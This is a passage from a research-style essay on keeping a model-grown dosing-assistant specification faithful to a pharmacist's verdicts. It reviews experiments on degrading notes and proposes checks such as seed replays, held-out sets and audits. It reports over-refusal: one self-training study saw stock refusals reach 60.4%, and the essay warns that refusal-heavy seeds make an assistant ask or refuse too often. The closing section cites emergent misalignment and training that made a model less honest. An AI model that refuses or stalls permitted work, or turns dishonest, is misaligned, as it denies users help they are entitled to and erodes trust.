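None of these experiments grew a specification, and the mathematics fits some parts of the process better than others. The most general point is that a round based only on the previous round's output can't contain more information about the pharmacist's standards than that output did. This is true of text as well as regression weights, so new knowledge has to come from the seed, the verifier or fresh cases.

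Convergence to the verifier's view is less certain outside regression. Yi and colleagues point out that their proof assumes a single true answer, which may not exist for language. A written rule also can't change gradually, the way a number can move from 9.5 to 11. The rule "Ask for the weight before giving a child's dose" either keeps the word "child's" or loses it, so a specification might stay stable for many rounds and then change abruptly.

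Written rules are more vulnerable to a few bad examples than trained models are. Training averages over thousands of examples, so a few bad ones may have little effect, whereas an extractor that reads ten cases can turn two mistakes into a rule.

They also have an advantage over trained models, because a program can copy a sentence exactly, while every new model in these experiments had to relearn everything from data and lost something each time. The 2% loss in the pool model therefore applies only to items that a round rewrites or judges again. If the company keeps an approved rule unchanged and adds exceptions beneath it, only the exceptions are at risk, but if a model restates the whole document in every round, the whole document is at risk.

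## What happens over many rounds of rewriting?

Several teams have measured how useful a model's notes remain when the model keeps rewriting them. Most of these notes are lessons about how to do a task, such as solving a puzzle or buying the right item in an online shop. None of the experiments had a model rewrite rules about how an assistant should treat people, so applying the results to a specification is an inference. It seems reasonable because both involve consolidation, in which a model reads records of particular cases, writes general statements, and revises them as more records arrive.

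### Accuracy rises, then falls

The most detailed evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. They studied software agents that write down a lesson after each task and consult their lessons before the next one. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based simulations, online shopping, and puzzles with colored grids.

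The puzzles give the clearest results because the researchers generated them and knew every solution. The model sees pairs of grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle selects certain shapes, such as the largest ones, and does something to them, such as changing their color. A behavioral rule has the same two parts, a condition and a response.

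GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any notes. The researchers then had it write lessons using only the correct solutions to those puzzles. It kept solving them when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% (10 of 19) by the tenth round. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate and the main text gives it as the success rate, but the plotted result matches the count of 10.

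The difference was smaller when Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated after each puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, so the starting figure of 100% was probably too high.

A larger set partly avoids this problem. It contains 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes in at least five of ten runs.

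| Lessons | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1 | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

The first round of lessons barely changed GPT-5.4's average success rate, but left it no longer able to solve 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of ten attempts. Its success rate on the other 22 must have risen to about 83%, from at most 63% before. Rewriting a specification could have the same effect, with better answers to common questions hiding a complete failure on a few kinds of case.

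Scores in the simulated science experiments also rose at first, peaking after about 20 updates, and then declined until the hundredth. In the online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but only 20% with lessons from 128, which was no better than with no lessons.

Starting from good lessons didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote a set of lessons for the household chores, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them. The lessons became less useful to all three models that used them. A company that pays for a strong model to write its specification and a cheap one to maintain it might see the same result.

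Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four newer models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No notes (%) | Peak (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without notes, GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting score, and the other two did worse than without notes. The peak is the best of several measurements, so some fall from it would be expected by chance, and GPT-5.5's rise was only one puzzle. The falls of 22 points are harder to explain by chance.

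Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The researchers knew which kind of puzzle each lesson came from, so they could trace how the lessons went wrong. They identified three mechanisms, each of which could damage a dosing rule.

The model may group cases that don't belong together. When it had to write lessons from eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles of different kinds. After ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, its notes contained a single lesson, which suited only one of the six kinds. Suppose a batch for the dosing assistant contains parents who leave out a child's weight and adults who don't say which of two tablet strengths they have. The assistant should ask for the missing detail in both cases, so the extractor groups them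 and writes "ask when a number is missing". When an adult asks for the standard dose without mentioning their age, the assistant now asks for their age instead of answering.

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times while looking at one puzzle, whose solution was to recolor the largest object. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to measure. The pharmacist's rule is to ask for the weight unless the message gives "the child's own weight". If a rewrite shortens this to "a weight", a mother who gives only her own weight gets a dose for her son without being asked for his.

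The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow set of cases. When the model repeatedly saw the same few puzzles of one kind, it still solved those puzzles but failed on simple variations. Suppose nearly every new question during a flu season is about one brand of fever syrup. The extractor might narrow the rule to "ask for the child's weight before giving a dose of fever syrup". This rule fits the recent cases, but the assistant would stop asking for the child's weight when a parent asks about an antibiotic.

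An exception can disappear over several rewrites without anyone deciding to remove it. One lesson was to keep only the shapes inside a frame, and its first version added that the solver sometimes has to mirror them. A later version replaced the mirroring with recoloring, and the final one replaced the recoloring with shifting. Each rewrite kept the general procedure but only the most recent variation. A dosing rule with several exceptions could lose them in the same way, one batch at a time.

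Failed attempts caused a different problem. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failures along with its successes, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a recurring bug in the failed programs as a deliberate technique. Two of the five final lessons described this technique, which none of the puzzles required. An extractor that is given rejected responses also needs the pharmacist's reasons for rejecting them, or it may turn their errors into lessons too.

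### Editing, adding and deleting

A model can do harm during an update by losing information when it first summarizes a case, misreading a new case because of an old lesson, or damaging an old lesson by editing it. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could do at each update.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
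|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Without any notes, accuracy was 38.6%. The researchers conclude that editing lessons in place does more damage than any other single part, but the figures only partly support this. Banning edits while leaving the old lessons visible gained 6.8 points, and also hiding them gained another 20. Three of the results also seem to come from single runs, while repeated runs of the first version varied by about 7 points.

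The effect of hiding old lessons also depended on how often the model updated them. When it handled eight puzzles at a time, hiding them gave slightly worse results in the available comparisons. It also led to nearly five times as many lessons, because the model couldn't see what it had already written, and the notes eventually grew too long for the model to read.

Allowing deletion but not editing looks more practical. It beat adding alone at both batch sizes and kept the collection smaller. In a specification, the extractor could propose adding or removing a rule, but could not reword one that the pharmacist has approved. If she wants different wording, she can approve the new text as a new rule and retire the old one, which also leaves a record of the change.

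Larger batches also helped. In ten repeated runs with rewriting allowed, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% when the model updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated them after each one. A model can more easily group related cases when it has more of them to compare. The pharmacist's company could therefore collect new judgments for a few weeks before extracting rules from them.

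### Keeping the cases beside the rules

The best result in the comparison above came from giving GPT-5.4 the original solutions and writing no lessons. In ten runs, this raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 38.6% to 76.6%, and the advantage did not shrink as more solutions arrived. Plain-language explanations of the solutions worked nearly as well (70.4%).

Results on the household chores were similar. The next table shows average success over four repeats, with three published methods that turn records into lessons. The records in the second row are short summaries of single attempts, which the model never merged.

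| What the agent consults | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 51 |
| Records of earlier attempts | 91 | 82 |
| Lessons from Agentic Context Engineering | 75 | 60 |
| Lessons from Agent Workflow Memory | 69 | 46 |
| Lessons from Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57 | 48 |

Records don't always give the best results. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps such as email, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with Agentic Context Engineering and at most 70% with any selection of records.

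Zhang, Lin and colleagues next tested whether a model does better when it can choose to keep a puzzle's original solution, delete it, or turn it into a lesson. The model filled its space for solutions and wrote few lessons. Nearly all the benefit came from the solutions. With only the lessons, the model did no better than with no notes, and it did at least as well when it could not write lessons as when it had the choice.

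According to the abstract, agents that could choose whether to write a lesson were twice as accurate as those that had to write one every time. But a comparison over ten runs doesn't show a steady advantage. After 400 steps, the agents that could choose scored higher when updating after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower with batches of 8 (39.8% against 47.8%) and batches of 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). The evidence for keeping the original cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence for trusting a model to decide when to generalize.

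For the dosing assistant, keeping the original cases means storing each of the pharmacist's judgments in her own words and showing the executor the most relevant ones alongside the rules. The records in the puzzle experiments held correct solutions, but most of a company's pool consists of the executor's judgments, and keeping a wrong judgment unchanged preserves the mistake.

Rules would still be necessary. The researchers acknowledge that a growing collection of records eventually becomes too large to use and is hard to combine into answers to new questions. A prompt can hold forty cases but not forty thousand. Nor can a regulator or a new colleague be expected to infer the company's policy from a pile of transcripts.

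### Vague prompts and sudden collapse

Notes can also get worse suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this, which it calls context collapse. An agent on AppWorld used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent had scored without notes. This is one extreme case, from one method, of what can happen when a model rewrites a whole document.

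A slower loss comes from what they call brevity bias, the tendency of automatic prompt-improvement methods to settle on short, general instructions. In their example, from earlier research on generating software tests, repeated improvement kept producing nearly the same request for tests "to ensure methods behave as expected". The dosing equivalent would be "ask for any information needed to give a safe dose". A pharmacist would probably accept that instruction, but the executor couldn't tell from it whether a nurse has to state an adult's weight.

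Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, is meant to prevent both problems by replacing full rewrites with small, itemized updates. A model is prompted separately to attempt the tasks, draw lessons from what went right or wrong, and turn these lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the existing list, so no model has to restate the old ones. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it misled the agent.

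On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5% as they worked through the test tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%. ACE did this without correct answers, because the model got useful feedback from whether its programs ran or crashed.

Without such feedback, ACE could reduce accuracy. In a test that involved labeling terms in financial documents, the model's accuracy was 70.7% without notes, 76.7% when ACE had the correct answers to learn from, and 67.3% when ACE had to work without them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can contaminate the notes when nothing reliable corrects them. A conversation about doses is more like this labeling task than like writing a computer program, because the transcript may not show that the assistant made a mistake. If it asks a nurse an unnecessary question, for example, she may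 simply answer it.

ACE also removes duplicates by comparing embeddings. Like the coding rate in Auto-Rubric, the comparison could treat "ask for the weight before giving a dose" and "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose" as the same entry.

The 2026 experiments suggest that itemized updates don't prevent a gradual decline. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran seven published methods for 400 steps, each fell from its peak in at least one setting. ACE had the largest fall, 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell by 10 points on AppWorld and 7.6 on the shopping task. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 50-point drop, even measured from the best result. Adding entries one at a time protects the old ones from careless rewriting but doesn't make the new ones correct. A long list can also mislead an executor even if each entry was reasonable when the model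 wrote it.

A better prompt can recover some of the loss. Ten rounds of updates lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the puzzles to 47.9%, and instructions found by an automatic search raised it to 66.3%. Those instructions were to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with the model's own reasoning. This remedy would defeat the purpose of a specification, because the company wrote the rules so that the model wouldn't rely on its own reasoning.

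### What a short note leaves out

In the puzzle experiments, lessons got worse as the model revised them. Notes can also fail by never stating the rule. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures this with 56 small text-based games that have hidden rules. In one, the player must set two dials to match a pair of lamps and press two buttons in the right order. The rules of every game can be summarized in 300 characters. Agents given such a summary nearly always won, while those given nothing rarely did.

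Eight agents played a game one after another. Each played once, from a new starting position, and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared these chains with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. All six models gained less from experience in the chain than as a single agent, by between 19% and 48%. For four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent on its second or third attempt.

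Two further versions of the experiment show where the loss came from. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest, averaged over the last four attempts. The maximum score is 5.

| What each new attempt starts from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, without a note | 4.29 |
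| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played all the games. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered performance by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing the full record.

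Chance probably inflated some of these figures, because Liu selected the games with the largest losses. Across all 56 games, access to the full record recovered about 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

Liu then checked the notes against the known rules. If a note stated a fact correctly, the next one did too in 89% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements made up about 6% of the facts in later notes, and the next note repeated them in 60% of cases and corrected them in 16%. A chain of notes is therefore fairly good at preserving rules already found, but poor at finding rules that take several attempts to see.

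Telling agents to write better notes made little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when each agent had to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

Suppose the pharmacist wants the assistant to ask adults about one painkiller only if they also take a blood thinner. Three successive batches each contain one such case. In a single batch, the blood thinner looks like an incidental detail, so the extractor doesn't mention it. If the extractor receives only the current rules and the latest batch, it never receives the three cases together, whereas access to all the earlier cases might let it identify what they have in common.

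These chains were still improving at the eighth attempt, whereas the lessons in the puzzle experiments eventually got worse. The two results are compatible, because Liu stopped after eight attempts, while the four newer models in the puzzle experiments peaked after 32 to 128 steps. The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of the same size would occur in real work. But they show more directly than most tests whether rules survive being passed on, because the correct rules were known in advance.

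### Training on the model's own answers

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), an earlier study, concerns behavior more directly, but it changed the model's weights instead of its notes. Wang, Ma and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B, 16 human-written principles and a few example conversations. The model answered a set of questions with the principles and examples in its prompt. They then trained it on those answers with the principles and examples left out of the prompt. In each later round, the newly trained model answered new questions, and they trained on those answers.

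The first version used the same five examples every time, and two of them were refusals. After three rounds, 60.4% of the model's answers were stock refusals beginning with phrases such as "As an AI language model". The researchers then assembled 48 more varied and informative examples, only five of them refusals, and drew four at random for each batch of questions. This reduced the share of stock refusals to 23.4%.

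Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of examples. But the share of refusals among the examples also fell, from 40% to about 10%, and that alone might explain the improvement. Even with the larger set, the model's refusal rate was more than twice the rate in its examples, though some of the extra refusals may have been appropriate. Still, a company that fills its seed set with difficult cases, where the right response is to ask or refuse, could produce an assistant that asks or refuses far too often.

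With the varied examples, performance improved for the first three to five rounds and declined between the fifth and seventh. It declined faster on tasks that required written answers than on multiple-choice questions. Training on easy questions before hard ones improved the results further. The researchers chose this order to reduce error accumulation, because a model is more likely to answer easy questions correctly and it learns from those answers first.

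The researchers attribute the later decline to the lack of new information in the model's own output and to its growing confidence in its most common answers, which leaves less variety to learn from in the next round. Besides the questions, the only new material was the examples in the prompt, and even 48 of them did not prevent the decline. The researchers therefore added a separate validation set to determine when to stop training.

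## Which checks keep the result faithful to the seed?

A company that grows a written specification can likewise keep some verified examples out of the loop as a validation set and use them to decide whether to continue. This check may show that something has gone wrong but not which rule is at fault or which later judgments depend on that rule. The company behind the dosing assistant could therefore combine it with several other checks.

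Before the first round, the pharmacist freezes her 40 seed cases so that nobody else can change her verdicts. She also judges a random sample of real users' questions, which the extractor never sees. In each round, the extractor proposes small changes to the rules and lists the verified cases that support each one. The company tests the changed rules on all 40 seed cases and searches for counterexamples. If the pharmacist approves the changes, the executor judges a batch of new cases, and she audits a sample of its judgments. A stopping rule that the company wrote in advance determines whether another round can start.

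| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the seed set | Rules that no longer match the original verdicts | Rules that fit the seeds but fail elsewhere |
| Held-out examples | Rules that fit only the cases the extractor saw | Rare errors, unless the set is large |
| Support records | Rules and judgments that depend on a withdrawn case | Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet |
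| Small edits | Accidental changes to approved rules | New rules that are wrong from the start |
| Search for counterexamples | Conditions that are too broad or too narrow | Distinctions that nobody thought to vary |
| Audits by the pharmacist | Mistakes that the models share | Her own mistakes, and most rare ones |
| Stopping rule | Further rounds after quality has fallen | Damage done before the company stops |

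No study seems to test all these checks together on behavioral rules. Lee and Kahng come closest with their growing test set and neighbouring cases, but their system had no support records or audits. Most of the evidence for the other checks comes from code and from databases of facts.

### Replaying the seed set

The executor replays the seed set by deciding all 40 cases under the current rules, and a program compares its decisions with the pharmacist's. The company has to check this result separately from agreement with the whole pool, or a rule like "ask for more information before giving any dose" could pass again.

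*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar test for computer rules that decide whether applicants qualify under a law. Experts write cases with expected outcomes, including some that test exceptions and overrides, and a program reruns every case whenever someone revises the rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends also rerunning a frozen set of cases when the model or the documents it consults change. The dosing company should therefore rerun the seed set when it replaces its executor, even if the rules haven't changed. The pharmacist can still revise a verdict when her standard changes, as long as she records the revision.

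A failed replay is strong evidence of a problem, but a perfect replay is only weak evidence that the rules will work on new cases. The extractor wrote its rules to fit these 40 cases, and the company discarded any rules that didn't, so the rest were bound to pass. A document that only listed the 40 questions with their answers would also pass, but it wouldn't help with a 41st question. The parent rule would pass too, even though it lets the assistant tell a babysitter a child's dose without asking for the child's weight.

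The software that runs the test can also fail. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) describes a study of agents that build knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them). The software stored a message about a usage limit as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts, and two runs finished normally without extracting anything. If the dosing company's program counts only wrong answers, a similar fault could look like a perfect score, so the program should also check that every case received a valid decision.

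### What held-out examples can show

Held-out examples are more informative because the extractor can't fit its rules to them. How much they prove depends on how many there are. If the rules get a share p of random questions wrong, the chance that they get n questions all right is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect result 5% of the time:

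p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Held-out cases, all decided correctly | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After ten perfect results, the rules could still be wrong up to about a quarter of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, or ten hours of the pharmacist's time at two minutes each. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

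These limits hold only if the cases are a random sample and nobody used them to choose the rules. The seed cases meet neither condition, so a perfect replay of all 40 doesn't justify the 7.2% limit in the table.

A random sample also contains few rare cases, so the pharmacist needs a second held-out set of rare but dangerous cases, scored separately.

Held-out examples become less useful with repeated use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that developers who keep adjusting a prompt against a fixed test set may improve its results only on that set. Suppose the company tests 20 versions of its rules on the same ten cases, and each version has a true error rate of 26%. Each then has about a 5% chance of getting all ten cases right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one version does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Real versions share many mistakes, so the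 figure would be lower, but the best score among the 20 would still be misleading.

The company can use one held-out set to choose between versions and keep another unopened until it has chosen one. If someone shows the extractor a held-out case to explain a failure, that case has to move to the ordinary test set, and the pharmacist needs to judge a new case to replace it.

### Recording what supports each rule

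When the pharmacist withdraws a verified case, the company has to find everything that depended on it. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s worked on the same problem with truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it if those reasons fail. *PACMI* (2026) applies these systems to the memory of AI agents.

Each rule or judgment in a specification needs a list of sets of verified cases, each enough on its own to support it. If a case is withdrawn, the rule or judgment stays as long as at least one of its sets is intact.

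Suppose the pharmacist mistakenly approved the judgment that the assistant should ask a midwife for her patient's details before giving a standard adult dose. The extractor then wrote a rule about health professionals, and the executor applied it to new cases.

| Rule or judgment | Verified cases that support it | After withdrawing the midwife's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: ask health professionals for the patient's details | The midwife | Remove |
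| A paramedic asks for a standard adult dose: ask | The midwife | Judge again |
| A school nurse asks for a pupil's dose without a weight: ask | The midwife, or the parents who left out the weight | Keep |
| Rule: ask for the weight before giving a child's dose | The parents who left out the weight | Keep |

Each list has to include verified cases, not just the previous step. Otherwise the rule about health professionals and the paramedic's case could each cite the other, and both would remain after the withdrawal.

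Choudhary tested whether a language model can keep such records accurately. The model built a knowledge graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. For each addition to the graph, the model had to list the sets of source statements that supported it. To check a list, Choudhary withdrew either the retracted papers or every statement that expressed an unsound type of relation, then asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion.

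| Item | Correct after withdrawing papers (%) | Correct after withdrawing relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that two names mean the same thing | 68 | 85 |
| Summary with one list for the whole text | 33 | 36 |
| Summary with a separate list for each sentence | 100 | 88 |

All the errors in the second row were summaries that the test kept but should have removed, because it counted evidence for one sentence as support for the whole text. The 33% comes from only seven summaries, one of which the test left undecided. In ten further random withdrawals, the test wrongly kept 41% of summaries.

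A dosing rule can have the same problem. The seed cases about parents support most of the pharmacist's latest rule about children's weight, but only the later cases about a babysitter, a grandfather and a school nurse support the words "whoever is asking". If the whole rule had a single list of supporting cases, those words would stay even after the pharmacist withdrew all three later cases. Each condition and exception therefore needs its own list.

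Another option is to extract all the rules again without the withdrawn case and compare the two versions. This doesn't work well if the extractor gives different results each time. In Choudhary's study, two graphs built from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

Choudhary acknowledges that asking the model again can also fail, because the model may reach the same conclusion from its general knowledge even if none of the remaining sources supports it. For example, it would probably write a rule about children's weight without seeing any of the pharmacist's cases. A person therefore has to check that the listed cases support the rule.

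### Small edits and full retests

The best test of small edits comes from software. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves written descriptions of existing programs. Each description states what one part of a program, such as a function, does. A model writes new code from the descriptions without seeing the original code, and a second program tests the new code. If it fails, the descriptions are probably missing something.

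SpecForge revises one description at a time, except when functions call each other in a circle, and leaves the others unchanged. It then has the model rewrite the code for the whole module and reruns every test. All the tests are needed because the model reads all the descriptions together, so a change to one can alter the code it writes for another. Rules in a dosing specification can affect each other in the same way. After adding an exception about fever syrup, the company should replay every seed case, not just those about syrup.

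SpecForge keeps an archive of earlier versions to protect what already works. A version leaves the archive only when another does at least as well on every part of the program. If an edit repairs one function but breaks another, the search can continue from either the old or the new version. At the end, SpecForge returns the version in which the most parts passed all their tests.

It also finishes each function before working on the functions that depend on it. In a dosing specification, that would mean defining who counts as a child before refining the rules about children.

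Cheng and colleagues compared SpecForge with other methods on 20 modules with 247 parts. The table shows the percentage of parts that passed every test in a set hidden from the search.

| Method | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Context Engineering | 62.8 | 74.9 |
| One part at a time, in random order | 49.7 | 59.5 |
| One part at a time, dependencies first | 54.3 | 64.4 |
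| DocSearch | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| SpecForge | 90.9 | 94.9 |

DocSearch, an earlier method from the same group, accepts an edit only if no part gets worse. SpecForge scored an average of 5.7 points higher than DocSearch across five models, perhaps because this rule can leave DocSearch with no acceptable edit.

Small edits alone were not enough, since both methods that only revised one part at a time did worse than Agentic Context Engineering, which rewrote everything. DocSearch and SpecForge did far better, but they differ from the simpler methods in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole gain to protecting earlier successes.

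Rewriting all the descriptions caused regressions. Agentic Context Engineering adds to its own notes in small steps, but in this experiment a model used the notes to rewrite every description each time. With GPT-4o, the share of tests passed under this method fell from 38% to 30% between the 10th and 20th attempts, before eventually reaching 64%. In one module, two functions that had passed all their tests passed only 50% and 75% of them after a rewrite. GEPA, which also rewrites all the descriptions, peaked at 37% and fell to 24%.

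SpecForge can use the original program to get the right output for any input, but a dosing company has no such program. A model can therefore invent test inputs and run the program to get the answers. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the executed tests with a model's judgment of the code, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 93.2% to 73.6%. With a much smaller set of executed tests, the share was still 87.5%.

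No program can determine what the pharmacist would decide about a new question. The closest equivalent is to ask her, and she can judge only so many cases. The SpecForge results suggest that a few reliable verdicts may guide the process better than a model's opinion on every case, though the experiment didn't test this on behavioral rules.

### Removing old rules

If the company mostly adds rules and exceptions, the document will keep growing. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tracked the instructions for AI agents that maintained one person's files. The instructions grew to 3.5 times their original length in 18 days, and started growing again after he cut them by about a third.

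To find out whether old fixes were still necessary, he recreated the situations that had prompted them, with and without each fix. A newer model completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the original failure didn't recur with or without the fix. But he ran each version only three times. By the formula above, three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, a limitation he acknowledges in more general terms. Three clean runs would therefore be too little evidence to justify deleting a rule about children's doses.

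Support records can help the pharmacist find rules that cover the same verified cases. If two rules do, the pharmacist can compare them and decide whether to retire one, and a replay will show whether the other still handles those cases.

### Searching for counterexamples

Counterexamples come from two kinds of variation, one that should leave the answer unchanged and one that should reverse it. To produce the first kind, a model rewords a question without changing its meaning, a technique that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also recommends. When a father asks how much syrup to give his daughter, the assistant's decision shouldn't change if he calls her "my little girl" instead. A program can detect a changed decision without asking the pharmacist for a new verdict.

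For the second test, the model changes a question just enough that the answer should reverse. Suppose a mother says that her child is 19 and asks for the standard dose of a painkiller. The patient is an adult, so the assistant should answer. An executor that understands "child" as "son or daughter" would ask for the weight instead. The pharmacist has to judge such cases, because a model that misreads the rule may also mislabel the test. After she judges a question, it joins the permanent test set.

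The search can only vary details that someone, or some model, thinks of. *Confidently Wrong* reports a similar limit in its own tests, which cover only the scenarios that experts define. Even with generated cases, participants in Lee and Kahng's study covered an average of only 58% of the 24 categories the researchers used to describe comments, compared with 49% in the plain editor. For the dosing assistant, questions from real users are the best protection against such gaps, because a user may mention kidney disease when nobody at the company has thought of it.

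### Auditing the cases furthest from the seed

The pharmacist can't review every new judgment, so she should concentrate on those furthest from her own. A judgment is one round from the seed if the rule behind it came directly from her cases, and two rounds away if that rule came from first-round judgments. The company can store the number of rounds with the support record.

Suppose the pool contains 360 unverified judgments and the pharmacist has time to review 60. An even sample takes the same share of each group, while a weighted sample takes 20 judgments from each. The last column shows what she finds in the weighted sample.

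| Distance from the seed | Judgments in the pool | Even sample | Weighted sample | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 240 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Two rounds | 90 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| Three rounds | 30 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

If 6 of the 30 most distant judgments are wrong, an even sample has about a 30% chance of including none of them, while the weighted sample would almost certainly include at least one.

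The pharmacist found 5 mistakes in 60 judgments, or 8.3%, but this overstates the error rate of the pool because she sampled its worst part more heavily. To correct for that, she multiplied each group's error rate by the group's size and added the results. The estimated total is 0 × 240 + 0.05 × 90 + 0.20 × 30 = 10.5 mistakes, or 2.9% of the 360 in the pool.

The weighting makes the audit less informative about the largest group. Even if twenty judgments are correct, about 13% of the 240 nearest cases could still be wrong. If the executor made a consistent mistake in the first round, an even sample would be more likely to reveal it, so the pharmacist could alternate between weighted and even samples.

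Before seeing the executor's decision, she should write down her own. Otherwise she may accept a plausible answer that she wouldn't have given herself.

A model can help a human reviewer look for mistakes but can't replace her. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three models search his files for 47 known outdated statements. The best model found about half in a single run, and nine runs across the three models all missed the same 12. False alarms were rare, so the models' findings were worth following up, but a report of no mistakes would have been weak evidence that the files had none.

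The same model found 80% of the planted errors. A company that plants obvious mistakes in its pool to test a verifier may therefore overestimate how many real mistakes the verifier will catch.

### When to stop

As in the early work on word lists, checking the newest additions is a better way to decide when to stop than checking whether the items in the pool agree with each other or the rules have stopped changing.

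The company could, for instance, have the pharmacist review 30 random judgments from each round and pause if she finds two or more mistakes. The next table shows how often this rule would lead to a pause, assuming that each judgment has the same chance of being wrong.

| True error rate in the newest round | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 95% |

The rule catches a bad round reliably but often misses a moderate decline. It will also cause false alarms if the company runs many rounds. With a steady error rate of 2%, which the company might consider acceptable, the chance of at least one pause in ten rounds is 72%. The company should therefore respond to a pause by investigating and taking a larger sample, rather than automatically ending the project.

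A failed seed case should also stop the next round until someone has found the edit that caused the failure. If the pharmacist can't repair the rules, the company returns to the last version that passed and uses the support records to find the judgments that depended on the faulty edit.

Even without mistakes, more rounds may not be worthwhile. The company could stop if two rounds in a row fix no failures on real users' questions. It would then test the rules once on the final held-out set. If the result is poor, it can go back to improving the rules, but the next final test will need new held-out examples.

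### Testing a model trained on the result

All these checks apply to the written rules and the judged cases. If the company also trains a model on the cases, the training may change how the model behaves on subjects the cases don't cover.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases in which training data had unexpected effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training models on insecure code could make them misaligned in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In another study that year, models trained on outdated names for birds behaved as if they were living in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that training data about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, less honest.

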